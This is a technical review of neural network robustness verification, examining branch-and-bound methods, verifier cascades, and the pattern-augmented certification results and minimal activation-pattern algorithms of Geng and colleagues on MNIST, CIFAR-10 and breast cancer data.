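In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the verifier tries out several splits before choosing one. For each candidate, it counts how many other neurons become stable in each half. If the counts are a and b, one version of the score is a·b/(a + b + 1). Stabilising nine neurons in one half and one in the other scores about 0.8, while five in each scores about 2.3. The formula gives balanced splits higher scores because the verifier has to prove both halves.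 The trial can also show that another neuron is active in both halves. That neuron is then active in the whole region, so the verifier never has to split on it. Davis and colleagues added the method to Marabou and α,β-CROWN, and report solving up to 57% more problems.

Li, Song and Li use the failed bound to decide what the verifier should do next. A linear lower bound has its minimum at a known corner of the ball, and running the network there shows whether that corner is a real counterexample. If it is not, the relaxation was too loose at that point, and the verifier should split on a neuron that caused the error.

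Their example has two neurons with the same influence on the output. One has inputs between −2 and 18, the other between −4 and 4. At the false counterexample, the upper line is 1.0 above the true ReLU value for the first neuron and 2.0 above it for the second. Splitting on the second neuron therefore removes twice as much error, even though the first neuron's wider range suggests a larger error. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this rule reduced both the number of subproblems and the running time.

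*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) saves time by skipping levels of the branch and bound tree. Ordinary branch and bound computes new bounds after every split, although most of them will still be negative. The paper's tool, BMiner, uses the rate of improvement to estimate how many neurons it must fix before the bound turns positive, and skips the bounds in between. On 500 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, the better version of BMiner proved 373 properties, compared with 364 for α,β-CROWN. It took 17% to 29% less time on average, depending on the network, but up to 16.7% more in the worst cases.

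These gains are useful but modest, and none of them changes the statement being certified. For every extra input that such tools certify, weakening that statement with a pattern would have been unnecessary.

### A pattern-augmented proof covers one branch

Branch and bound splits the ball using the same kind of constraint that makes up an activation pattern. Li, Song and Li define a subproblem as the part of the ball on which certain neurons have required states. In pattern notation, this is B(x, ε) ∩ R(P), the set that pattern-augmented robustness covers. Duong and colleagues call each path through the search tree a partial activation pattern.

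Branch and bound must prove every part, however, while a pattern-augmented proof covers only one. When a verifier splits the small network on h2 at ε = 0.4, the pattern "h1 active, h2 inactive" covers the half that the verifier can prove and excludes the half with the counterexample.

When BMiner skips levels, it leaves parts of the ball still to be proved, and a pattern does the same. Suppose BMiner fixes neurons a, b and c at once and proves the resulting part. Three parts remain: one where a has the opposite state, one where a is as before but b is opposite, and one where a and b are as before but c is opposite. In general, a pattern that fixes n neurons leaves up to n parts to prove. The digit-0 pattern on MNIST fixes 751 neurons, so it would leave up to 751 parts. The number is smaller if some of those neurons cannot change state within the ball, which is likely when ε is small.

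If none of the remaining parts contains a counterexample, a verifier with enough time can extend the pattern-augmented proof to the whole ball.

A branch-and-bound run that reaches its time limit has often verified some parts of the input region. Formally, each of these partial proofs is also a pattern-augmented result. But the verifier chose those patterns to speed up its search, and a given part may not contain the original input. A class pattern comes from the training data, which gives some reason to expect genuine inputs to follow it.

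Davis and colleagues' scoring formula shows how the two goals differ. A split that makes one half very easy and leaves the other very hard is a poor choice for branch and bound, but it may be ideal for a pattern-augmented proof because the hard half doesn't have to be proved.

### When the pattern only makes the verifier's job easier

Fixing a neuron makes it linear, which removes its relaxation error. It may also narrow the ranges of neurons in later layers until they become stable too. Duong and colleagues built their tool, VeriStable, around detecting stable neurons during the search. This detection, together with parallel processing and restarts, let VeriStable solve 12 times as many problems as its predecessor, NeuralSAT.

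The true minimum margin cannot fall when a pattern fixes another neuron, because the region only shrinks. The computed bound occasionally falls, however, because α,β-CROWN chooses new slopes for its lower lines after a split. Ren and colleagues tested five networks and found that the bound fell after 0.1% to 3.4% of splits. So a pattern helps the verifier in nearly all cases, even if it excludes no counterexample.

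The small network at ε = 0.3 is such a case. Plain verification fails with intervals alone. Adding the pattern "h1 active, h2 inactive" sets h2 to zero and raises the interval bound from −0.5 to 0.5, so the pattern-augmented proof succeeds. It covers the inputs from 0.5 to 1.0, five sixths of the ball. The linear relaxation proves the entire ball with hardly any extra work, so the user of the pattern would have given up a sixth of the ball unnecessarily.

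Patterns do not make every verification problem easy. Davis and colleagues include a set of pattern specifications among their benchmarks for Marabou because the regions are broad and numerically challenging. A pattern that isn't restricted to a small ball around an input can leave a very large region to check, even if it fixes many neurons.

### Are patterns themselves a form of abstract interpretation?

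Geng and colleagues suggest that their method can be seen as a kind of abstract interpretation, the program verification technique that most incomplete verifiers are based on. Abstract interpretation replaces the exact set of states a program can reach with a simpler set that contains all of them, so if the simpler set is safe, the program is too. Interval bounds and linear relaxations both work this way. They may include impossible combinations of values but never leave out a possible one. Geng and colleagues argue that a pattern similarly replaces each neuron's exact value with "active" or "inactive", and they propose finer categories for future work, such as values up to 0, from 0 to 1, and above 1.

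The comparison is right about the simplification but gets the direction of the approximation wrong. To describe the ball from 0.4 to 1.2 by an activation pattern, an abstract interpreter would have to leave h2 unconstrained, because h2 is active on only some of these inputs. The resulting pattern, "h1 active", includes the counterexample at 1.2, so the proof rightly fails. The class pattern also requires h2 to be inactive, which removes inputs from the ball. A sound abstraction may add inputs but not remove them, so an interval proof holds for the whole ball, while a pattern-augmented proof holds only for the inputs in the ball that match the pattern.

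The remark fits better if it refers to simplifying the training data of a class. At δ = 1.0, every training input of the class follows the pattern, so the pattern is an abstraction of those inputs. Below 1.0, it may not be, because it may leave out some of them.

(The same passage calls every non-trivial property of a neural network undecidable, by analogy with computer programs. This is not true of the ReLU networks in question. They have a finite number of activation patterns, and a linear program can check each one, although there may be far too many to check in practice.)

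### How many failures are the verifier's fault?

The most direct evidence comes from running weak and strong verifiers on the same network. De Palma and colleagues did this for networks trained with MTL-IBP, a certified training method that combines interval bounds with attacks. Each row below is a separate network. The incomplete verifiers failed to certify some correctly classified images, and the last column gives the share of these that branch and bound certified.

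| Dataset and ε | Standard accuracy | Certified by intervals | Certified by intervals or CROWN | Certified by branch and bound | Share of failures rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25% | 96.67% | 97.17% | 98.38% | 58% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.80% | 92.45% | 92.45% | 93.62% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 80.11% | 0.00% | 51.35% | 63.24% | 41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.35% | 34.64% | 34.64% | 35.44% | 4% |
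| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 37.56% | 0.11% | 23.65% | 26.09% | 18% |
| ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, 1/255 | 20.15% | 1.41% | 10.87% | 12.13% | 14% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, complete verification raises certified accuracy by nearly 12 percentage points. Someone who turned to a pattern after CROWN alone failed would often be settling for a weaker claim than a complete verifier could prove. At 8/255 the gain is only 0.8 points, so a better verifier would rarely make the pattern unnecessary.

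Interval bounds alone certify nothing at ε = 2/255 but 34.64% at 8/255, even though the ball is larger, because they had far more weight in the training of the 8/255 network (0.5 compared with 0.004). A bound's looseness depends at least as much on the network's training as on ε.

The rescue rates are minimum figures, because branch and bound did not settle every image. De Palma and colleagues allowed up to 1,800 seconds per image, and except on MNIST they could stop earlier if a timeout looked likely. The remaining failures, about 17 points at 2/255 and 18 at 8/255, include both images with real counterexamples and undecided images. On the similar CIFAR-10 networks that Kaulen tested for the 2026 competition, timeouts for the narrower architecture were far rarer than these failures, which suggests that most of the failures are real counterexamples.

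An "undecided" result can be misleading, because the problem may have a counterexample that the verifier missed. In Ren and colleagues' tests, α,β-CROWN left 129 of the 500 problems unsolved. It found counterexamples for 7 of the 500, while Oliva, a branch-and-bound tool that prioritizes finding counterexamples, found them for 44. At least 37 of the 129 unsolved problems therefore have a counterexample, so neither a longer run nor a tighter bound could have produced a proof for them.

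For networks trained only to resist attacks, however, a large share of failures may be due to the verifier, because De Palma and colleagues note that verifiers cannot give guarantees for these networks in any feasible time. They cite an ImageNet network that withstood attacks on 57.70% of images at ε = 4/255. The best certified accuracy at the time was 9.54%, on smaller images and at ε = 1/255. The two figures come from different networks, so the gap between them doesn't measure loose bounds alone. But for networks trained only to resist attacks, a pattern may well be helping to certify inputs that are actually robust.

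The computation that complete verification requires also affects how researchers tune their networks. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* uses faster, incomplete verification to search for good training settings, and complete verification for the final assessment. De Palma and colleagues' figures suggest that the incomplete results are close to the complete ones at 8/255 but can be well below them at 2/255.

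### Running several verifiers in turn

A sound verifier never certifies a false statement, so an input is certified once any one verifier succeeds. *Cascading Robustness Verification* therefore starts with the verifier that needs the least computation and runs more demanding ones only on the inputs not yet certified. The cascade certifies every input that at least one of its verifiers can certify, so it always certifies at least as many as the best of them.

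The experiments used two MNIST networks with 500 hidden neurons each, at ε = 0.1. One verifier used linear programming and the other used semidefinite programming, a tighter relaxation that also constrains products of neuron values and takes far longer. One network had been trained with linear programming bounds and the other with semidefinite programming bounds.

On the network trained with semidefinite bounds, linear programming certified 42% of inputs and semidefinite programming certified 88%. So at least 46 of the 58 percentage points that linear programming failed to certify were due to the verifier rather than the network. On the other network, linear programming certified 82% and semidefinite programming again certified 88%. An attack succeeded on the remaining 12%, so no verifier could have certified more.

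The cascade also reached 88% on both networks, but cut the average time per image from 329 minutes to 191 on one and 59 on the other. A faster version, which adds constraints step by step and skips those that barely improve the bound, took 111 and 35 minutes. These times are still very long for such small networks, and the experiments did not include the leading branch-and-bound tools.

In one example from the same work, the cascade clearly beat both of its members. The looser verifier, which needs less compute, certified 14% of the inputs, the tighter one 22%, and the two together 36%, so they had no certified input in common. In theory the tighter verifier should have certified everything the looser one did, but its calculations often failed to converge, and the looser one succeeded on some of those inputs.

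Most serious verification already works as a cascade. De Palma and colleagues, for example, ran intervals and CROWN before branch and bound. One could easily add a pattern-augmented check as a final stage for the inputs that still fail, but the guarantee about the union would no longer hold, because it assumes that all the verifiers prove the same statement. Inputs certified only under a pattern need their own column in the results, because adding them to certified accuracy would inflate that figure.

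### What the pattern did in the original experiments

When Geng and colleagues tried to use patterns to certify inputs that had failed plain robustness verification, they deliberately chose inputs with known counterexamples. No verifier could have certified these inputs at the same ε without the pattern, so in these tests the pattern did more than compensate for an incomplete verifier.

The answer is less clear for individual wrong classes. The paper's main example is the image of a 1 at ε = 0.2, which Marabou checked against each of the nine other digits with a ten-minute limit. Without a pattern, Marabou found counterexamples for three digits and timed out on the other six. With the class pattern at δ = 0.99, it proved that the network never classifies the image as any of the nine.

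Three digits had counterexamples, so they could not have been proved without restricting to the pattern. The verifier timed out on the other six, so it is unknown whether the network ever makes the mistake inside the ball for those digits. A faster verifier might have proved some of the six without a pattern. That would have been a stronger result for each digit, but the image as a whole would still have failed plain verification.

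## How many inputs has the method certified?

Geng and colleagues tried pattern-augmented certification on 14 inputs that had failed plain verification, seven from MNIST and seven from CIFAR-10. At δ = 0.99, all seven MNIST inputs passed at ε = 0.05 and six passed at ε = 0.3. Fewer CIFAR-10 inputs passed, even though their test was easier. No later work seems to have certified a larger set of failed inputs this way, so most of the direct evidence for the method still comes from these few proofs.

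### Where the inputs came from

The networks and inputs come from the 2021 round of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers. Its report, *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), describes an MNIST benchmark with three fully connected networks with 2, 4 and 6 layers of 256 neurons each. Verifiers had to decide whether each network was robust on the same 15 images at ε = 0.03 and ε = 0.05, for a total of 90 problems. Without any pattern, α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 49, found counterexamples for 21 and left 20 undecided.

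Geng and colleagues kept only the inputs with known counterexamples, which left six for the 4-layer network and one for the 6-layer network. For CIFAR-10, they chose seven inputs with known counterexamples on a convolutional network with 2,568 neurons. This network is the smallest of the three in its benchmark and classifies only 63.14% of test images correctly.

The experiments used Marabou as the verifier and limited each search to 10 minutes on MNIST and 30 minutes on CIFAR-10. In the 2021 competition, 26 of Marabou's answers conflicted with those of other tools, the most of any entrant. Judging by its scores, all 26 were on a benchmark of networks with pooling layers, which the networks in these experiments do not have.

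### Results on MNIST

A full certificate for an MNIST image takes nine proofs, one against each wrong digit. The table shows how many of these proofs Marabou completed for each input. For δ = 1.0, it also shows what happened to the rest.

| Predicted digit | Layers | Proofs at ε = 0.05, δ = 1.0 | Counterexamples | Timeouts | Proofs at ε = 0.3, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
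| 1 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 9 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

All 63 proofs succeeded at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.99. The paper mentions this result but doesn't give it in a table. For six of the seven inputs, however, it follows from the proofs at ε = 0.3, because the larger ball contains the smaller one.

At δ = 1.0, the method fully certified only one input, an image of a 0. This is the strongest single result in the paper, because almost 99% of test images of a 0 follow the pattern for their class. Five of the other inputs still have counterexamples that follow the class pattern, and every search on the 6-layer network timed out. The method's success on MNIST therefore depends mostly on lowering δ to 0.99.

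The certification of the paper's main example, an image of a 1 at ε = 0.2, also depends on δ. Marabou ruled out all nine wrong digits with the pattern at δ = 0.99, but at δ = 1.0 it ruled out only 3 and 6, found counterexamples for 0, 2, 8 and 9, and timed out on 4, 5 and 7. It had also timed out on 9 without any pattern, but the counterexample for 9 found at δ = 1.0 lies in the same ball, so at least four of the nine wrong digits have counterexamples under plain verification.

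The one failure at ε = 0.3 was an image of a 9. Pattern robustness, the property that every input following a digit's pattern gets the right class, is almost certainly false for 9 on that network. Marabou found an input that follows the pattern for 9 but for which the network scores 4 at least as high as 9. The only exception would be if this input lies exactly on the pattern's boundary, where the solver can report false problems. Marabou timed out on five other digits. Geng and colleagues proved pattern robustness for the digit 1. If that proof concerns the 4-layer network, as seems likely, the two images of a 1 in the table were bound to pass at any ε, so their success at 0.3 adds no evidence.

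Each of the seven certificates is informative only if its input follows its own class pattern, and the paper does not report whether the inputs do. If these seven follow their patterns as often as other test images of the same digits, the chance that all seven do is about one in four. The chance may be lower, since images with counterexamples nearby are probably less typical of their class.

Seven inputs are also too few to estimate a success rate. If the method worked on only 65% of failed inputs, it would still succeed on all seven about 5% of the time.

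### Results on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 test checked one wrong class per input instead of all nine. Geng and colleagues followed the competition, which used the next class in the dataset's fixed order. For an image of a cat, they checked only whether the network could label it "deer". The paper therefore doesn't report a full certificate for any CIFAR-10 input.

The table shows how many of the seven inputs passed this narrower test.

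| ε | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.024 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Four of the 63 searches timed out, but the other results settle all four. Two inputs timed out at ε = 0.024 and δ = 0.95, although Marabou proved the same property for them at ε = 0.12. The larger ball contains the smaller one, so the count at ε = 0.024 and δ = 0.95 should be four instead of two. In the other two cases the property fails, because Marabou found a counterexample for the same input, either in a smaller ball or under a more specific pattern, that also lies in the region where the search timed out.

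Geng and colleagues describe ε = 0.12 as ten times the verifiable bound, comparing it with ε = 0.012, the smaller of the benchmark's two values. But verifiers could hardly prove anything there either. Across the benchmark's three CIFAR-10 networks, α,β-CROWN verified one problem and found counterexamples for 52. The larger ball does have 10^3072 times the volume of the smaller one, as the paper notes, but the proofs cover only the part of each ball that follows the pattern, and the paper does not measure the size of that part.

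One input, which the network classifies as an automobile, failed in all nine settings. At ε = 0.12, each colour value can change by about 31 of its 256 levels, so some counterexamples may not be recognisable pictures. Geng and colleagues suggest using these "garbage" counterexamples to refine the pattern.

The paper doesn't report what share of CIFAR-10 test images follow their class pattern, so the three successes at ε = 0.12 and δ = 0.90 are hard to interpret. On MNIST, the share is below 8% at δ = 0.90. If it is similar on CIFAR-10, most of the certified inputs probably lie outside their own pattern.

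### How many test images follow their class pattern?

For MNIST, Geng and colleagues counted how many of the 10,000 test images follow the pattern for their own digit. They also counted how often images of other digits follow it.

| Digit | Test images | Own images, δ = 1.0 | Own images, δ = 0.99 | Own images, δ = 0.95 | Own images, δ = 0.90 | Other digits' images, δ = 1.0 | Other digits' images, δ = 0.99 |
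|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 980 | 967 | 775 | 376 | 111 | 20 | 1 |
| 1 | 1,135 | 1,124 | 959 | 456 | 126 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,032 | 997 | 792 | 261 | 43 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,010 | 980 | 787 | 320 | 92 | 13 | 2 |
| 4 | 982 | 959 | 766 | 259 | 76 | 25 | 3 |
| 5 | 892 | 874 | 677 | 226 | 24 | 32 | 1 |
| 6 | 958 | 937 | 726 | 200 | 45 | 26 | 4 |
| 7 | 1,028 | 1,003 | 809 | 357 | 144 | 28 | 2 |
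| 8 | 974 | 941 | 696 | 192 | 44 | 22 | 3 |
| 9 | 1,009 | 967 | 828 | 277 | 73 | 12 | 4 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **9,749** | **7,815** | **2,924** | **778** | **208** | **24** |

Overall coverage falls from 97.5% at δ = 1.0 to 78.2% at 0.99, 29.2% at 0.95 and 7.8% at 0.90. It also becomes more uneven across digits. At δ = 0.90, the pattern covers 14% of the 7s but less than 3% of the 5s.

On MNIST, δ = 0.99 looks like a reasonable compromise. At δ = 1.0, nearly every image follows its pattern, but most of the proofs fail. At 0.95 and below, most images no longer follow their pattern, and the proofs at ε = 0.05 already succeed at a higher δ. The CIFAR-10 results are less encouraging because more of the proofs need a low δ.

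Lowering δ reduces the number of images that follow the wrong pattern, from 208 at δ = 1.0 to 24 at 0.99, one at 0.95 and none at 0.90. These cases matter because the method could certify an image of a 7 as a 1 if it follows the pattern for 1. The certificate would be valid, since it concerns only what the network answers, but the answer would be wrong.

Geng and colleagues argue that many of these cases are due to the labels, and show badly drawn digits that a person might also read differently from the label. One of these pictures is labelled 7, and they caption it as a disagreement between the label and their verified pattern for 1. But in their coverage table, no image of another digit follows the pattern for 1 at δ = 0.99, so the picture probably belongs to the pattern at δ = 1.0, for which Marabou found counterexamples.

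### The 84% figure

The paper's best-known result is that a verified pattern covers 84% of the test images of the digit 1 (959 of 1,135) at δ = 0.99. The digit 1 has the highest coverage of the ten digits, and those 959 images make up 9.6% of the whole test set.

This restriction is easy to miss. Geng and colleagues write of "recalling 84% of the data on MNIST" in the paper's abstract, and their conference slides give the figure as 84% of test images. They do state in the body of the paper that the pattern is for the digit 1.

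The 84% is also not a certified accuracy. Running the network on one of the 959 images is enough to learn that it classifies the image as a 1. The proof shows that the network gives the same class to every other input that follows the pattern. It doesn't show that any of the 959 images is robust in the plain sense, because a small change could push an image out of the pattern and into another class. For comparison, De Palma and colleagues certified 98.38% of MNIST test images at ε = 0.1 without a pattern, though on a network that they had trained for the purpose.

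A pattern-augmented counterpart to certified accuracy would need a result for every test image. At nine searches per image, MNIST would require up to 90,000 searches, which could take 625 days on one machine with a ten-minute limit on each, so the small samples are understandable. Pattern robustness takes far fewer searches because one set of nine proofs covers a whole class. Testing the other nine digits would have required 81 more searches, or at most 13.5 hours at the same limit. The paper reports this test only for the digit 1, and the failed image of a 9 suggests that at least one other digit would not have passed.

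### Can an input follow two patterns?

On MNIST, non-ambiguity failed for all 45 pairs of digits at δ = 1.0 and held for all 45 at δ = 0.99. The paper does not report how many of the 45 proofs were trivial and how many needed Marabou.

The patterns for different digits still share most of their neurons. At δ = 0.99, between 83% and 91% of the neurons in a digit's pattern also appear in the pattern it overlaps with most. This is compatible with the proof, because two patterns are separate if they place opposite requirements on even one neuron.

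At δ = 1.0, one image can follow several patterns, so the 208 cases may include some images more than once. Non-ambiguity rules this out at δ = 0.99, so the 24 cases are 24 different images. At this δ, 7,815 of the 10,000 test images follow the right pattern, 24 follow a wrong one and 2,161 follow none.

But the property does not guarantee correct answers. The counterexample for the image of a 9 follows the pattern for 9, so it cannot follow the pattern for 4, yet the network gives 4 at least as high a score as 9.

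### The preprint and later tests

The paper first appeared as a preprint, *Toward Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022), which defines δ the other way round. Its δ = 0.01 corresponds to 0.99 in the ICML version, and its δ = 0 to 1.0. Some figures in the ICML appendix still use the old labels. The preprint's abstract also claims that the method can verify predictions over the entire input space, which the ICML abstract narrows to "a significant region of the input space". The later wording is right, because even the proof for the digit 1 covers only inputs that follow the pattern.

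The only retest so far appears to be the follow-up paper on minimal patterns, which three of the original researchers wrote with a new colleague and published in May 2025. In it, Geng and colleagues computed the patterns at δ = 0.99 again for the 4-layer MNIST network and found lower coverage:

| Digit | 2023 paper | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.1% | 71.5% |
| 1 | 84.5% | 70.1% |
| 4 | 78.0% | 75.2% |

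The figure for the digit 1 fell by 14 percentage points, and neither paper explains why. The 2023 paper does not state which of its two MNIST networks the coverage table describes, so the two sets of figures may come from different networks. The follow-up also shows that much smaller patterns can cover nearly all test images.

The follow-up reports that its patterns for these digits passed verification, but it does not make clear whether the proofs cover every input that follows a pattern or only those inside a perturbation ball. The abstract of the 2024 preprint says it will verify the network's global robustness, while the published abstract by Geng and colleagues refers only to its "robustness properties". The follow-up does not revisit the 14 failed inputs or report a certified accuracy.

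It adds two datasets. On a breast cancer dataset, with a network of four 32-neuron layers, the full patterns at δ = 0.95 covered 81.4% of the test cases in one class and 80.3% in the other. These percentages imply a test set of only about 114 cases. On VGG-19, a large image classifier, the patterns covered about 40% of the training images in the five largest classes, but the network was too large for the researchers to verify any of the patterns.

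## How much of the pattern does the proof need?

A class pattern includes every neuron that is in the same state for enough training inputs, whether or not the proof needs it. Each unnecessary requirement excludes inputs for no benefit. In the follow-up to their 2023 paper, Geng and colleagues therefore start from a class pattern that the verifier has proved and remove as many neurons from it as they can without losing the proof. On MNIST, this removed about a third of the requirements and raised coverage to 97–99% for the three digits they tested.

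Freeing a neuron lets more inputs follow the pattern, so coverage can only rise or stay the same. On the aircraft steering network, a more general pattern raised the share of the region that the verifier could cover from 21.37% to 54.43%. But the proof becomes harder. The larger region may contain a counterexample, in which case no proof exists. Even if it doesn't, the verifier may have to split one more neuron.

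### What makes a pattern minimal?

A proved pattern is minimal if the proof fails for every strictly more general pattern, so no requirement or group of requirements can be dropped without making the proof fail.

Provability is monotone, meaning that adding a requirement to a pattern never breaks a proof, because the longer pattern covers fewer inputs. Likewise, a counterexample that follows a pattern also follows every more general pattern.

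Neurons can be tested one at a time, because if the proof still holds with a group of neurons freed, it also holds with only one of them freed. So if no single neuron can be freed, no group can be either.

If removing one part of a pattern breaks the proof, removing more parts cannot repair it. This does not always hold for circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an example in which three components output x2, x1 and x1, and the circuit outputs 1 if an odd number of those outputs are 1. The two copies of x1 cancel out, so the result is always x2. Removing one copy breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves a smaller circuit that works.

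Which neurons the proof needs also depends on the region. In the small network with h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(x − 1), the pattern "h1 active, h2 inactive" certifies x = 0.8 at ε = 0.4. But h1 is active throughout that ball, so "h2 inactive" is enough. Over the whole number line, the proof needs both, because the two classes tie when x is zero or less.

### Coarsen frees one neuron at a time

The simplest of the three algorithms, Coarsen, first checks whether the verifier can prove the full pattern. If not, it stops, because any more general pattern would also fail. Otherwise it goes through the fixed neurons in order. It frees each one, calls the verifier, and fixes the neuron again if the proof fails.

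For example, take a network with four hidden neurons and the class pattern 1 0 1 1, where 1 means active, 0 means inactive and a dash will mean free. Suppose that every counterexample has one of three sets of neuron states: 0 1 1 1, 0 0 0 1 or 1 0 1 0. Coarsen then runs as follows:

| Step | Pattern tested | Counterexample that follows it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the full pattern | 1 0 1 1 | none | proved |
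| Free neuron 1 | – 0 1 1 | none | neuron 1 stays free |
| Free neuron 2 | – – 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 | neuron 2 fixed again |
| Free neuron 3 | – 0 – 1 | 0 0 0 1 | neuron 3 fixed again |
| Free neuron 4 | – 0 1 – | 1 0 1 0 | neuron 4 fixed again |

The resulting pattern is – 0 1 1, which fixes three neurons. One pass is enough. Neuron 2 was needed even when the rest of the pattern was at least as strict as it is at the end, so a second pass could not remove it.

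If Coarsen goes through the same neurons in reverse order, it ends with 1 – – 1, which keeps only two neurons. Both patterns are minimal. To rule out a counterexample, a pattern must keep at least one neuron whose state is the opposite in the counterexample. For 0 1 1 1 that is neuron 1 or 2, for 0 0 0 1 it is neuron 1 or 3, and for 1 0 1 0 it can only be neuron 4. Keeping neurons 1 and 4 rules out all three counterexamples, and so does keeping neurons 2, 3 and 4.

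A minimal pattern is therefore not always the smallest one. The preprint of the follow-up, *Learning Minimal NAP Specifications for Neural Network Verification* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), defined a minimal neural activation pattern (NAP) as one with the fewest fixed neurons, which Coarsen is not guaranteed to find. The published version changed the definition. The preprint also included Refine, an exhaustive algorithm that finds the smallest pattern by trying combinations in order of size. With n neurons, Refine can need 2^n − 1 calls, or about 5 × 10^30 for a pattern of 102 neurons.

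After the initial check, Coarsen needs one call per fixed neuron, and each call is a verification problem. At the published limit of five minutes per query, the 751 calls for the digit 0 could take up to 63 hours.

### StochCoarsen frees random groups

StochCoarsen reduces the number of calls by freeing several neurons at once. In each trial, it keeps each fixed neuron with probability θ and frees the others. If the verifier proves the shorter pattern, the next trial starts from there. If not, the algorithm goes back and draws another random group. It stops when the pattern is down to a target size s.

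With a high θ, most trials succeed but free few neurons. With a low θ, each trial frees many neurons but usually fails. To find the best value, suppose that some set of s neurons is enough for the proof. A trial keeps all of them with probability θ^s, so a success takes at most 1/θ^s trials on average. Each success multiplies the number of surplus neurons by about θ, so starting from n neurons the algorithm needs about ln n / ln(1/θ) successes. The expected number of calls is then at most about:

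(1/θ^s) · ln n / ln(1/θ) + s + 1

This is smallest at θ = e^(−1/s). At that value θ^s is 1/e, so each trial has at least about a 37% chance of success, whatever s is. The bound becomes e·s·ln n + s + 1, which grows in proportion to s·log n. The argument follows one that Percy Liang, Omer Tripp and Mayur Naik published in 2011 for program analysis.

In the four-neuron example with s = 2, θ is about 0.61. A trial has a 37% chance of keeping neurons 1 and 4. Its actual chance of success is 46%, because it also succeeds if it frees neuron 1 and keeps the other three.

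The bound is low only when the proof needs few neurons. For n = 751 and s = 10, it is about 190 calls. For s = 480, the size that Coarsen reached for the digit 0, it is about 9,100 calls, 12 times as many as Coarsen makes.

In practice StochCoarsen made only 33 calls for that digit, fewer than the formula for θ can explain. With s = 480, a trial would free only one or two of the 751 neurons on average, so 33 trials would free about 50 even if they all succeeded. The actual run freed 219, so it must have used a much lower θ. Since nobody knows s in advance, Geng and colleagues describe adjusting θ during the run, lowering it after each proof and raising it after each failure so that about 37% of trials succeed. At that rate, each success in the digit-0 run freed about 18 neurons. This suggests that many different sets of neurons are enough for the proof, which the bound does not take into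 account.

The verifier has always proved the final pattern, but the pattern may not be minimal. Running Coarsen on it afterwards would ensure that it is. For the digit 0, this would take another 532 verifier calls, or 565 in total, still fewer than running Coarsen from the start.

### OptAdvPrune learns from counterexamples

OptAdvPrune chooses the neurons without calling the verifier. It attacks the training inputs to produce counterexamples and compares each one with the full pattern. It keeps every neuron whose state differs from the pattern in at least one counterexample, and frees the rest.

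In the four-neuron example, the counterexample 1 0 1 0 differs from the pattern only on neuron 4, so the proof needs that neuron. The counterexample 0 1 1 1 differs on neurons 1 and 2. The proof needs at least one of them, but the algorithm cannot determine which, so it keeps both. The resulting pattern, 1 0 – 1, happens to be provable. If the attack had found only 1 0 1 0, the algorithm would have kept neuron 4 alone, and the proof would have failed. If the attack had found all three counterexamples, the algorithm would have kept all four neurons, leaving the pattern no smaller than before.

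OptAdvPrune therefore needs the verifier to check its guess at the end. If the check fails, the algorithm can look for more counterexamples and try again.

Geng and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound on the "essential" neurons, which their formula defines as those in at least one minimal pattern. The bound holds if the attacks find every relevant counterexample, but no attack can guarantee that. On the breast cancer data, OptAdvPrune kept 61 neurons for class 0, including only 25 of the 31 that Coarsen kept. Either the bound missed six essential neurons or Coarsen kept some it did not need. For the digit 0 on MNIST, OptAdvPrune kept 618 neurons, including 445 of Coarsen's 480.

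The word "essential" is also misleading. The text describes essential neurons as ones that no minimal pattern can leave free. In the four-neuron example, only neuron 4 fits that description, but the formula counts all four.

### Results on breast cancer data and MNIST

The full patterns are the class patterns at δ = 0.95 for the breast cancer data and δ = 0.99 for MNIST. The first table shows how many neurons each pattern fixes, with the number of verifier calls in brackets.

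| Class | Full pattern | Coarsen | StochCoarsen | OptAdvPrune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, class 0 | 102 | 31 (102) | 42 (47) | 61 (1) |
| Breast cancer, class 1 | 93 | 32 (93) | 45 (41) | 54 (3) |
| Digit 0 | 751 | 480 (751) | 532 (33) | 618 (15) |
| Digit 1 | 745 | 491 (745) | 559 (27) | 630 (18) |
| Digit 4 | 712 | 506 (712) | 562 (25) | 699 (21) |

The second table gives the coverage of each pattern, as published.

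| Class | Full pattern | Coarsen | StochCoarsen | OptAdvPrune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, class 0 | 81.40% | 95.35% | 92.34% | 89.37% |
| Breast cancer, class 1 | 80.28% | 94.37% | 91.52% | 87.28% |
| Digit 0 | 71.51% | 98.78% | 93.01% | 81.32% |
| Digit 1 | 70.11% | 98.59% | 93.68% | 85.51% |
| Digit 4 | 75.24% | 97.45% | 93.64% | 84.12% |

On the small breast cancer test set, the figures are consistent with an increase from 35 to 41 of 43 test cases for class 0 and from 57 to 67 of 71 for class 1.

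On MNIST, Coarsen's patterns cover about as many test images as the 2023 paper's class patterns did at δ = 1.0. Those looser class patterns failed for the digits 0 and 1 because counterexamples followed them. Choosing neurons by whether the proof needs them therefore seems to give nearly the coverage of δ = 1.0 with the provability of δ = 0.99. This improves on adjusting δ, which adds or removes neurons without regard to the proof.

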